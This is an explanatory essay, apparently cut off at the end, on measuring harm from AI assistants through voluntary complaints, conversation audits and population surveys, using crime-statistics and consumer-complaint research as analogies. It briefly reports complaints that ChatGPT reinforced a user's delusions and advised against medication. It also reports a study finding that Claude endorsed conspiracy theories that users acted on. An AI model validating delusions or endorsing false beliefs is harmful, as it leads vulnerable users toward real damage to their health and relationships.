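# Random samples and voluntary complaints as measures of harm from AI assistants

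## Three ways to count harm from AI assistants

AI assistants are programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in response to ordinary language. Hundreds of millions of people use them every week for homework, computer code, and advice about illness, money and grief. Some of those people come to harm, but nobody knows how many. Criminologists have long had the same difficulty counting crime, because victims report only some offences to the police. Investigators can count harm from AI assistants by collecting voluntary complaints, reading a random sample of real conversations, or asking a random sample of people what happened to them. The results can differ by a factor of thousands, largely because the three methods count different things.

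### Dozens of complaints, half a million people

In the United States, a user who becomes delusional or acutely distressed while talking to a chatbot, or a relative of that user, can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on 93 complaints about ChatGPT from the year up to the summer of 2025, which the technology site obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Some concerned subscriptions that customers could not cancel or fake ChatGPT sites that had scammed people. Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints, and in seven the writer alleged psychological or emotional harm. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was in the middle of a delusional breakdown, not to take his medication and was telling him that his parents were dangerous. A user in Virginia, aged between 60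 and 64, reported going without sleep for more than 24 hours for fear of assassination. Gizmodo chose these eight for their content, so we cannot generalize from them to the other 85. It could not verify any of them because the FTC had redacted them to protect the writers.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* draws on a separate records request, which returned about 200 complaints against several AI companies combined, including xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

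The other count is OpenAI's own. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious trouble:

| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
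| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI gave percentages but not numbers of people. Irina Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites the 0.07% alongside the 800 million weekly users that OpenAI's chief executive had recently reported. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplies the figures to get about 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. One person can be in more than one group, so the three figures can't be added to get a total. OpenAI called the percentages its current best estimates and warned that they might change materially as its methods matured. It seems not to have published newer ones.

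### Why one number divided by the other is not a reporting rate

A reporting rate is the share of harmful events that somebody reports. Dividing the 93 complaints by 560,000 people gives about one in 6,000, and dividing the seven printed allegations of psychological harm by the same number gives one in 80,000. Neither result is a reporting rate, because the 560,000 is not a count of harmful events and the numerators do not count reports of those events. Reading either as a reporting rate would imply a huge dark figure, the criminologists' name for offences that happen but never enter the official record.

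The 560,000 figure counts people whose messages contained possible signs of an emergency. It doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI points out that mental health symptoms exist in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are unwell. Some of the signs will also be false alarms. The company compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. People in real distress may also have found the conversation useful.

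The two counts also cover different periods, a year for Gizmodo's complaints and a week for OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people. With only the weekly figure, the yearly number could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different people did each week.

The sources also differ in geography. OpenAI's percentages are for ChatGPT's users in general, while the FTC, an American agency, hears mostly from Americans, though the complaint texts that FedScoop obtained include one from a paying customer in Taiwan and one from a European citizen with cases open before the Irish and Norwegian data protection authorities.

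The last mismatch is in the unit, because the FTC counts letters. One writer in the same set calls the letter an urgent follow-up to an earlier complaint, so one grievance may appear twice. Another lost 8,571 to a fake hotel-review job on a website with "openai" in its address, which is a harm but hardly one that an AI assistant caused. Someone who complained only to OpenAI, or told only a doctor, may not appear at all.

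Under-reporting probably accounts for part of the gap, since it would be surprising if most people in a delusional crisis wrote to a federal agency. But the division can't show how large that part is, which was its purpose.

### Waiting, reading and asking

A voluntary report is any notice of trouble that someone chooses to send, such as a complaint to a regulator, a thumbs-down on an answer, or an entry in an incident database. Counting these reports is passive measurement, because the counter waits for them to arrive. They can be useful even when they aren't representative. An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses complaints to direct its investigations and to warn consumers about fraud trends, though it does not respond to each one. For that purpose, one detailed and accurate complaint may be more useful than a thousand vague ones.

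In a log audit, reviewers actively check a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often a defined problem occurs. A conversation can enter the sample whether or not anyone complained about it. Suppose reviewers draw 100,000 conversations at random and find the problem in 100. Their estimate is 0.1%, with a margin of sampling error of about 0.02 percentage points either way, provided that they judged each conversation correctly. The FTC's 93 letters have no such margin because nobody knows how likely each harmed person was to write one. OpenAI's estimates are similar to those from a log audit. They come from an automated system that flags conversations in real traffic, although the company did not say whether it scanned all conversations or a sample.

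A population survey questions a random sample of people. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), for example, surveyed American teenagers and their parents, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Such surveys have so far been better at measuring use than harm. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. That figure doesn't show how the advice turned out. Measuring harm would require asking about consequences, as victimization surveys do. In those surveys, interviewers ask a random sample of people which crimes they have suffered, including crimes they never reported to the police.

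Log audits and victimization surveys both use random samples and don't depend on complaints, but an auditor sees only the exchange and doesn't ask the user what happened afterward. One complaint in Gizmodo's set is about instructions for cleaning a washing machine, which allegedly left someone with burning skin. The transcript would show a question about a washing machine and a confident answer. A reviewer who knew some chemistry might spot the danger, but wouldn't learn of the burn unless the user came back to mention it. A survey interviewer could learn of it by asking that user about injuries.

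Reviewers can also notice problems that users miss. A person who followed bad advice about a medicine and later felt worse may never connect the two, and would then answer no to a survey question about harm from chatbots. A reviewer who reads the conversation can see that the advice was wrong.

### Harm, risk markers and breaches of policy

Harm is a setback to someone's health, safety, money, relationships or rights that an assistant at least partly caused. Causation is the hardest part to establish, and a transcript rarely shows it. A transcript can contain a risk marker, which is something in the text that makes harm more likely but does not show that harm occurred. All the percentages in OpenAI's table are shares of users or messages with risk markers. The Decoder went further when it wrote that about 560,000 people "could show psychotic symptoms" every week, because it inferred symptoms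 from signs in messages.

A breach of company policy is a response that fails the developer's own written standard, whatever the user's state and whatever happened next. OpenAI reports breaches separately from signs. It estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standard by 65% both in challenging mental health conversations and for self-harm and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It published these reductions without the starting rates, so readers cannot work out how many answers were bad, let alone how many people were worse off. The standard also leaves room for judgement. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

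Any of the three can occur without the others. In one of OpenAI's sample exchanges, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, and the model calmly denies that this is possible and suggests calling a crisis line. The exchange contains a clear marker and no breach, but the text doesn't show whether the user was harmed. Harm can also occur without any offending message. One complainant in FedScoop's set reported uncontrollable shaking and an inability to eat after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that they had come to depend on. If that account is accurate, a product decision caused the harm, and a reviewer could read every conversation the person had without finding a bad answer.

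Tests of a model also produce percentages, which are easily mistaken for counts of harm or breaches. On more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI's automated graders scored the updated GPT-5 at 92% compliance and the previous version at 27%. The previous version did not necessarily fail 73% of distressed users, because OpenAI had picked cases likely to draw out bad responses, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Tests by outsiders have the same limit. The nonprofit Common Sense Media set up more than a dozen accounts to test ChatGPT for Teens and found that alerts to parents about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or never, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were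 fully active. Even if Common Sense Media is right, its result shows that a safeguard can fail but does not measure how many families have been affected.

### Prevalence, incidence and the unit of count

Prevalence is the share of conversations, or of people, with a problem in a stated period. Incidence is the number of harmful events in that period, counting repeats. One complainant in Gizmodo's set described a session of about 57 minutes and 71 exchanges in which ChatGPT repeatedly assured the user that they were not hallucinating and then retracted the assurance. This is one person or one conversation when measuring prevalence, but it could be one event or dozens when measuring incidence, depending on whether the counter treats the session or each false assurance as the event.

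The choice between conversations and people matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 0.1% of conversations are harmful and that every user has 20 conversations a week. If the harmful ones fall on users independently, the chance of getting through a week without any is 0.999 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.98:

1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰ ≈ 0.02

So about 2% of users have at least one harmful conversation a week, twenty times the rate per conversation. This assumes that harmful conversations occur independently, and the share is lower if they are concentrated in a few users. A thousand such users have 20,000 conversations a week, of which 20 are harmful. If two people have ten each, the share of users with a harmful conversation falls to 0.2%, and if one person has all 20, it falls to 0.1%. It can be lower still where a few heavy users each have hundreds of conversations a week. The incidence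 is 20 harmful conversations per thousand users in every case, and an auditor who samples conversations without knowing which belong to the same user could not tell these cases apart.

OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania allow a rough check on which version is nearer the truth, because the company reported the share of both messages (0.01%) and users (0.07%) that it flagged. If users send an average of *m* messages a week, the average number of flagged messages per flagged user is 0.01% × *m* ÷ 0.07%, or *m*/7. With *m* at 28, a number chosen only for easy division, that is four, whereas it would be barely more than one if flagged messages occurred independently of each other. Because of rounding, the true share of messages could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, which would make the answer anything from two to six. Some clustering is to be expected anyway, since a person in a manic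 episode is unlikely to mention it in only one message.

Use is also uneven, which could add to the clustering. According to Geo News's October 2026 summary of OpenAI's first report on teenagers, they averaged under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. The summary gives no period for the 2%. Sessions that long are fairly common among teenagers over a year if the figure is the share on a typical day, but rare if it is the share who have ever had one.

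## What crime surveys and police records each get right

Counting crime raises the same problems of unit, period and definition as counting harm from chatbots. In the United States, and in England and Wales, police records and a large victimization survey have run side by side for decades. Comparing the two shows what each misses and how misleading either can be on its own.

### Why governments began asking victims

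France began collecting national figures on prosecutions and convictions in 1825. They left out every offence that never reached a court, but Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian pioneer of crime statistics, thought this need not matter because he assumed "a nearly invariable relationship" between the offences that courts dealt with and the unknown total. If courts always deal with the same fraction of crime, a 10% rise in the known part means a 10% rise in the whole. According to the encyclopedia entry *Statistics*, scholars and officials generally made this assumption until about 1925. Supporters of the FBI's national count of police records, which began around 1930, made a similar assumption, arguing that crimes known to the police had a steadier relation to crimes committed than court figures did.

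Testing Quetelet's assumption required a count that bypassed the police. In the late 1960s American police departments still sent the FBI little more than monthly totals in seven categories, and many people suspected them of manipulating the numbers. The National Research Council's *Surveying Victims* (2008) describes how a presidential commission on crime paid for a pilot survey of 10,000 households, the first on such a scale. The results implied that there were about three burglaries for every one reported, two aggravated assaults for every one, and three robberies for every two. The ratio therefore varied by type of crime, although Quetelet's assumption required it to be the same for all of them. The commission wanted such surveys to supplement police counts, not replace them.

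The permanent American survey, now the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), began in 1973. In a typical year, Census Bureau interviewers question about 240,000 people aged 12 or over, in 150,000 households, on their experiences of crime in the previous six months. The Crime Survey for England and Wales (CSEW) has estimates going back to 1981. Its interviewers ask people aged 16 or over about the previous 12 months.

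### Who and what each source leaves out

Both surveys sample private households, so they miss people who don't live in one. The NCVS leaves out homeless people, prisoners, nursing-home residents and foreign tourists, as well as children under 12. The CSEW leaves out care homes, student halls and prisons. Neither covers crimes against businesses, and neither counts murders, because the victims can't be interviewed. The CSEW also omits drug possession and other offences without a specific victim.

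Police records can include all of these, but only if someone brings the crime to police attention and an officer decides to record it. Police record fewer of the reported crimes than one might expect. In Germany, France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, researchers' estimates of how many crimes victims had reported were mostly well above the numbers police recorded, according to *Revisiting the ‘dark number of crime’* (van Dijk, 2010). In the United States, national figures also depend on police departments choosing to send their data to the FBI. In 2025, 17,075 agencies covering 96.2% of the population did so (WYDaily, 2026), and the FBI estimates the remainder.

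### Half of violent crime, but not a random half

*Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' annual report on the National Crime Victimization Survey, estimates that Americans aged 12 or over suffered 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people in 2024. The police heard about 11.2 of those 23.3, or 48%. The rate counts repeat victimizations of the same person, and the 1.45% of people who were victims averaged 1.6 victimizations each.

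The 48% is an average over crimes with very different reporting rates:

| Crime | Estimated victimizations, 2024 | Share reported to police |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 561,000 | 24% |
| Robbery | 642,000 | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,342,000 | 69% |
| Simple assault | 4,127,000 | 40% |

Robberies outnumber rapes and sexual assaults by only about eight to seven in this table. Multiplying each number by its reporting rate gives roughly 471,000 robberies and 132,000 rapes or sexual assaults known to police, a ratio of more than three and a half to one. Someone who had only the reported crimes would greatly overestimate how common robbery is relative to rape and sexual assault. Scaling up the total would not correct the mistake, because victims' crimes reach the police at different rates depending on the type of crime.

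Victims give many reasons for not reporting crimes to the police. Some fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender into trouble, while others think the police could not help or consider the matter private or trivial. These reasons discourage reporting of some crimes more than others, and there is no obvious reason why complaints about AI assistants should be different.

It is well established that reporting varies by crime, but the exact percentages, particularly the 24%, are much less certain. In 2023 the survey put the reporting rate at 46% for rape or sexual assault and 42% for robbery, but in 2024 robbery had the higher rate. Both changes were statistically significant by the bureau's tests. However, the 2024 estimates came from only half the sample, 109,341 people, because the bureau gave the other half a new questionnaire. At 2.0 rapes or sexual assaults per 1,000 people, a sample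 of that size would contain a couple of hundred such crimes at most.

### How violent crime rose 75% and fell 2%

The two American sources diverged most famously over 2022. In the survey, the rate of violent crime excluding simple assault (rape or sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) rose by 75%, from 5.6 per 1,000 in 2021 to 9.8 in 2022. The FBI's figures at first showed violent crime falling by 2%. "Did Violent Crime Go Up or Down? Yes, It Did" is a brief on the discrepancy by the criminologists Richard Rosenfeld and Janet Lauritsen. The discrepancy became a subject of argument in the 2024 presidential campaign.

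*The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) presents the survey and police series side by side. Its police series is a later estimate that the Bureau of Justice Statistics produces with the FBI from police data. That estimate includes homicide and is a rate per 1,000 residents of all ages, while the survey's rates are per 1,000 people aged 12 or over.

| Year | Survey, all serious violence | Survey, only what police heard about | Police-based estimate |
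|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 2019 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 2020 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 2022 | 9.8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 2023 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Unreported crime can't be most of the explanation, even if victims became less likely to call the police as violence rose. The middle column counts only crimes that came to police attention, and it rose by 62%, nearly as much as the total.

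Part of the survey's 75% rise from 2021 to 2022 comes from timing. The NCVS counts each crime in the year of the interview, not the year it happened. People interviewed in January 2021 described the second half of 2020, and someone attacked in December 2021 could not report it to the survey until 2022. This hardly matters in most years, but violence increased in the second half of 2021, and many of those incidents were counted only in the 2022 interviews. In *When Crime Statistics Diverge*, Lauritsen and Lopez (2025) sorted the incidents by the date they happened, and the 2021 rate rose from 4.7 to 6.1 per 1,000. (They divided by residents of all ages, so their 4.7 is the same estimate as the table's 5.6.) On the same base, the 2022 rate of 9.8 becomes about 8.2, so correcting 2021 alone would shrink the rise from 75% to roughly a third. A full correction would change the 2022 figure too.

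The survey's estimates may also have been too low before the jump. In 2020 and 2021, its estimate of serious violence known to police was under 3 per 1,000, while police themselves recorded 3.8. The recorded rate should not exceed the known rate, so either the survey was missing victims or an unusual amount of the violence affected people it doesn't cover. The bureau had suspended in-person interviews with new households early in the pandemic, although it regards the 2020 results as comparable with other years. Measured from 2019 instead, the rise to 2022 is 34% in the survey and about 8% in the police-based figures, a gap that is still wide but more plausible.

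The police figure for 2021 is partly an estimate. The FBI stopped accepting data in its old format that year, and many departments had not switched to the new one, so the share of the population living under a reporting agency fell from about 95% to 65%. The FBI had to estimate crime for the remaining third of the country, and then compare 2021 with 2022, when the data were more complete. Remrey and Tinney estimate the 2021 rate at 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.56 to 3.96, or about 5% either way. A fall of 2% is well inside that margin. Their estimate rises slightly to 4.0 in 2022, though the two years' intervals just overlap.

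The FBI also revises its counts as late data arrive, and in 2024 it changed the counts for several recent years without saying why. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, reports that the 2023 count rose from 1,218,467 violent crimes to 1,278,301, an increase of 4.9%. The first count for 2024 was 1,211,345, which is 0.6% below the original 2023 count and 5.2% below the revised one. Revisions of that size can reverse the direction of a 2% change.

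That leaves sampling error, the luck of which households the survey drew. The 95% intervals are 4.99 to 6.15 per 1,000 for 2021 and 8.72 to 10.88 for 2022. They are far apart, so luck can't account for the whole jump, but the increase could be anything from about 3.0 to 5.4 per 1,000. The intervals also don't account for any difference between people who answer and people who don't, which matters more as fewer people respond. Lohr reports that the response rate has dropped from nearly 90% in 1993 to about 49% in 2024, and to about 40% among people aged 18 to 24, who usually have the highest victimization rates.

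Serious violence probably rose between the two survey years, but by much less than 75%. Nobody can give a more precise figure, partly because no federal office ever investigated the discrepancy, as Lauritsen and Lopez complain.

### Agreement over decades

Lauritsen and Lopez find that the two sources agree much better over 1993 to 2023 as a whole than from year to year. Serious violence and burglary fell a long way in both. Motor vehicle theft was flat or falling in both from about 2010 to 2015, then climbed, especially after 2021. Since 2000, the FBI's rate of serious violence has not differed significantly, for any sustained period, from the survey's rate of serious violence that victims reported to police. We would expect this if the yearly disagreements come mostly from timing, patchy coverage and small samples. A crime that is counted in the wrong year distorts a comparison of neighbouring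 years but barely affects a thirty-year trend.

Even over ten years, the two measures may show different trends. The survey's rate of serious violence rose from 6.8 in 2015 to 8.9 in 2024, while the police-based rate was 3.7 in both years. Even the survey's estimate for serious violence reported to police, 5.3 in 2024, was clearly higher than the police-based rate.

The survey and the police records both show violent crime falling in 2025, but the survey shows a larger fall. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, put serious violence at 7.4 per 1,000 in 2025, down 25% from 9.9. The 9.9 comes from the new questionnaire, which picks up more crime than the old one (28.7 violent victimizations per 1,000 in 2024, against 23.3), so neither rate is comparable with those from earlier years. The FBI's count of violent crime fell by 9.3%, according to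 HSToday's *FBI Releases 2025 Crime Data Showing Sharp Drop in Violent Offenses*. The crime analyst Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, points out that the survey shows the larger drop for every type of crime, before accounting for its margin of error. Based on the standard errors that Truman and Tapp publish, the true fall in serious violence could be between about 0.3 and 4.7 per 1,000. A fall of 9.3% would be 0.9 per 1,000, which is within that range, so the two sources may be consistent.

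### How England and Wales divide the work

The Office for National Statistics publishes survey estimates and police figures on crime in England and Wales in one bulletin and tells readers what to use each for. From its survey, it estimates that there were 9.7 million crimes against people and households in the year to June 2026, including 4.5 million frauds.

The office added fraud and computer misuse, such as hacking, to the survey only in the year to March 2017. In that first year, they accounted for 5.2 million of 11.2 million incidents. The survey was meant to uncover hidden crime, but until then it had left out nearly half of what it now counts because nobody asked about it. Random sampling doesn't prevent such omissions, and a survey about AI assistants could just as easily have the same problem if it used a list of harms from 2023.

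The office prefers the survey for trends in theft, criminal damage, fraud, computer misuse and most violence. These crimes are common enough for a sample to measure, and victims often don't report them. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 fraud reports directly from the public and businesses in the year to June 2026, about one for every thirteen frauds estimated by the survey. That is not a true reporting rate, since many victims tell only their bank. For domestic abuse, the office uses a section of the survey that respondents fill in privately, because it trusts neither police data nor the ordinary interview.

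It prefers police data for homicide, weapons offences and robbery. Homicide victims cannot answer a survey, and the police learn of nearly every killing. Police counts can also be checked against other records. Lohr compares the FBI's figures for the United States with death certificates. Between 2023 and 2024, the homicide rate fell by 15% in the FBI's figures and by 13.5% in the death certificates. For knife crime in England, a similar check is hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object, which fell by 8% in the year to June 2026, while police-recorded knife offences fell by 6%.

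Robbery is hard to measure by survey because it is rare. The survey's estimate is 54,000 robberies in a population of about 49 million people aged 16 or over. At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 people would contain about 11, and chance alone could easily make it 6 or 17. A swing like that could be mistaken for a real change in the robbery rate. Police forces recorded 57,193 robberies of personal property over the same period, and a count that large is much steadier from year to year, provided that the recording rules stay the same.

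Police-recorded crime often rises or falls because recording has changed, not because crime has. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who uses or threatens violence against shop staff or anyone else on the premises, even just to escape, has committed a robbery of business property. Recorded robberies of business property then rose by 67%, to 31,089. Total recorded robbery rose by 10% in a year when robbery of personal property fell by 7%. Much of the increase came from officers recording as robbery what they might previously have recorded as shoplifting. Police-recorded violence has also grown greatly since 2015, mainly because forces became better at recording it, while the crime survey's estimate of violence fell by 36% in about a decade. In January 2014 the UK's statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation from police-recorded crime figures because the underlying data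 might not be reliable.

Crime appears to rise when police record it conscientiously and to fall when they record it carelessly or dishonestly. Van Dijk mentions suspicions that New York police officers, whose superiors held them to account for crime figures on their beat, reclassified victims' reports to keep the numbers down. An AI company that had to answer for its complaint total would have much the same incentive. If it made complaining easier and logged every complaint, it could look worse than a competitor that did neither.

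### Testing Quetelet's constant ratio

Quetelet's assumption is easy to write down. If *C* is the number of crimes and *p* the share that enters the record, then the recorded number is *R* = *p* × *C*. Between two years,

*R*₂ / *R*₁ = (*p*₂ / *p*₁) × (*C*₂ / *C*₁)

If the share of crimes that are recorded, *p*, stays the same, recorded crime rises and falls in proportion to actual crime, whether *p* is 90% or 9%. An incomplete record can therefore be a good guide to trends, but relying on it requires checking whether *p* has changed.

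American property crime gives a clean test because the survey measures both *C* and the share that victims report. From 2015 to 2024, the survey's rate of property crime fell by 12%, from 110.7 to 97.6 per 1,000 households. The share that police heard about fell from 35% to 31%, also a fall of 12%. Together, these declines reduced the rate of reported property crime by 22%. The police-based rate, which includes crimes against businesses, fell by 28%. In most single years the share changed by a percentage point or two, so Quetelet's "nearly invariable" would have seemed about right. Over nine years those changes added up, and the police-based rate fell by more than twice as much as the survey's rate.

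The ratio for serious violence is far less steady. The police-based rate divided by the survey rate was 0.68 in 2021 and 0.41 in 2022. Much of that swing comes from faults in both sources in 2021, so not all of it is evidence against Quetelet's claim that the ratio is steady. Without 2020 and 2021, the ratio still ranges from 0.41 to 0.59 over the decade, though some of that variation comes from sampling error in the survey.

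The two measures diverged for longer in the Netherlands, where recorded crime rose from 1980 until the mid-1990s while crime in the victim survey stayed roughly level. Van Dijk describes an analysis by Karin Wittebrood and Paul Nieuwbeerta that split the increase in recorded crime between 1980 and 2004 by cause. Almost the entire increase was in *p*. Almost three quarters came from police recording more of what victims told them, one quarter from victims reporting more, and only 1% from a greater risk of becoming a victim.

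Police records are an even worse guide to differences between countries. Across 39 countries, van Dijk found no significant correlation between the share of people who told interviewers they had been victims and the rate of crime in police records (*r* = 0.21). Finland has relatively little crime by the survey measure but some of the highest recorded rates in Europe, while Estonia shows the reverse. This is partly because victims in some countries are more willing to report crimes. For five common property crimes, victims' reporting rates in the 2004–05 surveys ranged from 70% in Austria to 35% in Bulgaria. When van Dijk compared police figures only with the crimes that victims said they had reported, the correlation across industrialised countries rose from 0.39 to 0.67 for theft and from 0.37 to 0.58 for assault. Correcting for reporting evidently helps, but it requires data from a victim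 survey.

All these tests treat the survey as the standard, but surveys miss some crimes too. People forget incidents, keep some from the interviewer, or never agree to an interview. Van Dijk compares the search for the true amount of crime to the search for the Holy Grail, and prefers to treat the two sources as measures of different things. These problems make any single ratio above less reliable. The assumption still fails, because the Dutch and English police changed what they recorded, whatever the true level of crime was.

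Quetelet's assumption of a steady ratio between reported and total crime comes closest to holding for car theft. American victims reported 72% of vehicle thefts in 2023 and 75% in 2024, and correcting for reporting barely changes van Dijk's correlation for vehicle theft. Owners have a strong reason to call the police because they need a report to claim on their insurance. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice has no insurance claim to file, so there is much less reason to expect a steady ratio between complaints and harm.

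## What voluntary reports measure

Voluntary reports probably miss much of the harm from AI assistants. To report a harm, a person has to notice it, recognise it as something to report and know whom to tell. The owner of a stolen car can do all three, but harm from an AI assistant is seldom so obvious.

### From a harmful answer to a recorded complaint

A harm is recorded as a voluntary report only if the user notices that something went wrong, attributes it to the assistant, knows where to report it and thinks the effort worthwhile, and someone then records the report. The losses at each step compound. If 60% of the harms that reach each of these five steps get through it, only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, are recorded.

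Some users never notice that they have been harmed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found users who had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed. Some of them ended relationships, moved away or confronted the supposed conspirators. Most said they still believed the theories, and people who think a chatbot has uncovered a plot against them have no reason to complain about it.

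Others notice the harm but can't tell what caused it. Someone who was ill, lonely or in debt before using the assistant has several possible explanations. Even specialists find this hard. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, describes a trial in which investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, though three of those patients had been taking a placebo.

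Patients who suffer side effects from medicines face much the same steps. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies of why patients don't report side effects. The most common reason, found in ten of the studies, was ignorance. Patients did not recognise the reaction, or did not know that they could report it, or how. Some thought reporting was the doctor's job, and some complained that the authorities had not responded to earlier reports.

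People who complain usually go to the seller first. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys of American fraud victims and found that about 45% had complained to someone other than family or friends. 30% had complained to a seller or manufacturer, fewer than 3% to any government body, and fewer than 1% to a state or federal one. If users of AI assistants behave similarly, developers receive at least ten times as many complaints as governments do, and the 93 ChatGPT complaints that Gizmodo obtained from the FTC came through one of the least-used channels.

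Whether a complaint seems worthwhile depends partly on how much the victim has lost. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, could measure complaint rates directly, because in nine fraud cases the FTC had both the company's customer list and the complaints. Five of the nine show how widely the rates vary:

| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
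|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company not named | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–90 |
| Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| Business opportunity (AdvStrategy) | 11,361 | 322 | 28 | $2,200 |
| Money transfers in impostor scams | 2,641 | 289 | 109 | $500 |
| Business opportunity (MoneyNow) | 1,801 | 259 | 144 | $2,800 |

The unnamed company had nearly 7,000 times as many victims as MoneyNow but only 16 times as many complaints. Complaint counts therefore rank the two correctly but greatly understate the difference in their number of victims. The size of the losses doesn't fully explain the difference in complaint rates, since victims of AdvStrategy lost more than those of the money-transfer scam but complained at about a quarter of the rate.

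People can also give up on a complaint while filling out the form. Until October 2020, people who wanted to report fraud on the FTC's website had to complete seven steps, and could not describe what had happened until the sixth. The complaint data did not include anyone who gave up partway.

### A fall in harm that looks like a rise

Quetelet's equation for crime works equally well for complaints:

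reports = events × reporting rate

Suppose that an assistant harms 1,000 people in a year and 5% of them report it, so the developer receives 50 reports. The next year, the developer fixes some faults and harm falls by 20%, to 800 people. The developer also puts a report button beside every answer, and the reporting rate doubles to 10%. It now receives 80 reports, 60% more than the year before, although the product has become safer.

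The FTC replaced its old online complaint form with one that had two steps, let people tell their story at the start, and urged them to help protect their community. The old site had told people early on that the agency could not resolve individual complaints. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) compared complaints just before and after the switch. Completed online complaints rose by 28%. The numbers of site visitors and phone complaints did not change, so the extra complaints came from people who would previously have given up. An analyst who saw only the online totals might have concluded that fraud had become more common.

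Publicity can change the reporting rate just as much, even when the form stays the same. In drug safety, *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* lists the notoriety effect and the Weber effect among the weaknesses of the US regulator's database. The notoriety effect is a rise in reports about a newly identified reaction, and the Weber effect is a surge in reports just after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. Rule changes also affect reporting. Reports of drug reactions in the European Union's database increased after a 2012 law let patients report directly, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* suggests that non-serious reports from people outside the health professions account for most of the increase.

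### Who complains

Making a complaint form easier to use changes who complains and what they complain about. After the FTC redesigned its form, complaints were 36% shorter and were easier to read, which Grosz and Raval take as a sign that less sophisticated consumers had begun to send them. Reports of telemarketing and impostor scams grew the most. These scams reach many people, few of whom lose money, so the new complaints may have been milder, although the share of people reporting a loss stayed the same.

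The redesign did not close the gap between white and non-white consumers. In the nine fraud cases, Raval found that complaints per victim fell by 61% as the black share of an area's residents went from none to all, and by 43% for the same change in the Hispanic share. Lack of information doesn't seem to be the reason, because the gap persisted among victims who had lost thousands of dollars and had a strong incentive to find out how to complain. Distrust of government is also an unlikely reason, since complaints to the private Better Business Bureaus followed the same pattern.

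In Hispanic areas, the gap was smaller where more residents were foreign-born or spoke a language other than English, which suggests that a language barrier does not explain it. Raval favours lower trust in society generally as the explanation, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect, and the data describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals. Language could still affect complaints about AI assistants, because someone who chats with an assistant in Tagalog may be unable to use a complaint form in English.

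Differences in reporting rates can hide a large difference in harm. Across all complaints in 2015, heavily black areas complained only slightly more per head than areas with few black residents. After Raval adjusted for their lower reporting rate, their implied rate of victimization was more than three times as high. Who complains also varies by agency. In a separate analysis of millions of complaints, Raval found that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which handles complaints about loans and banking, received a much larger share of its complaints from black and college-educated areas than the FTC did.

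### When users approve of the harmful answer

A thumbs-down is the easiest report to send. It takes one click, requires no knowledge of any agency, and sends the developer the conversation. This removes most of the obstacles to reporting a problem, but the user still has to notice the problem first.

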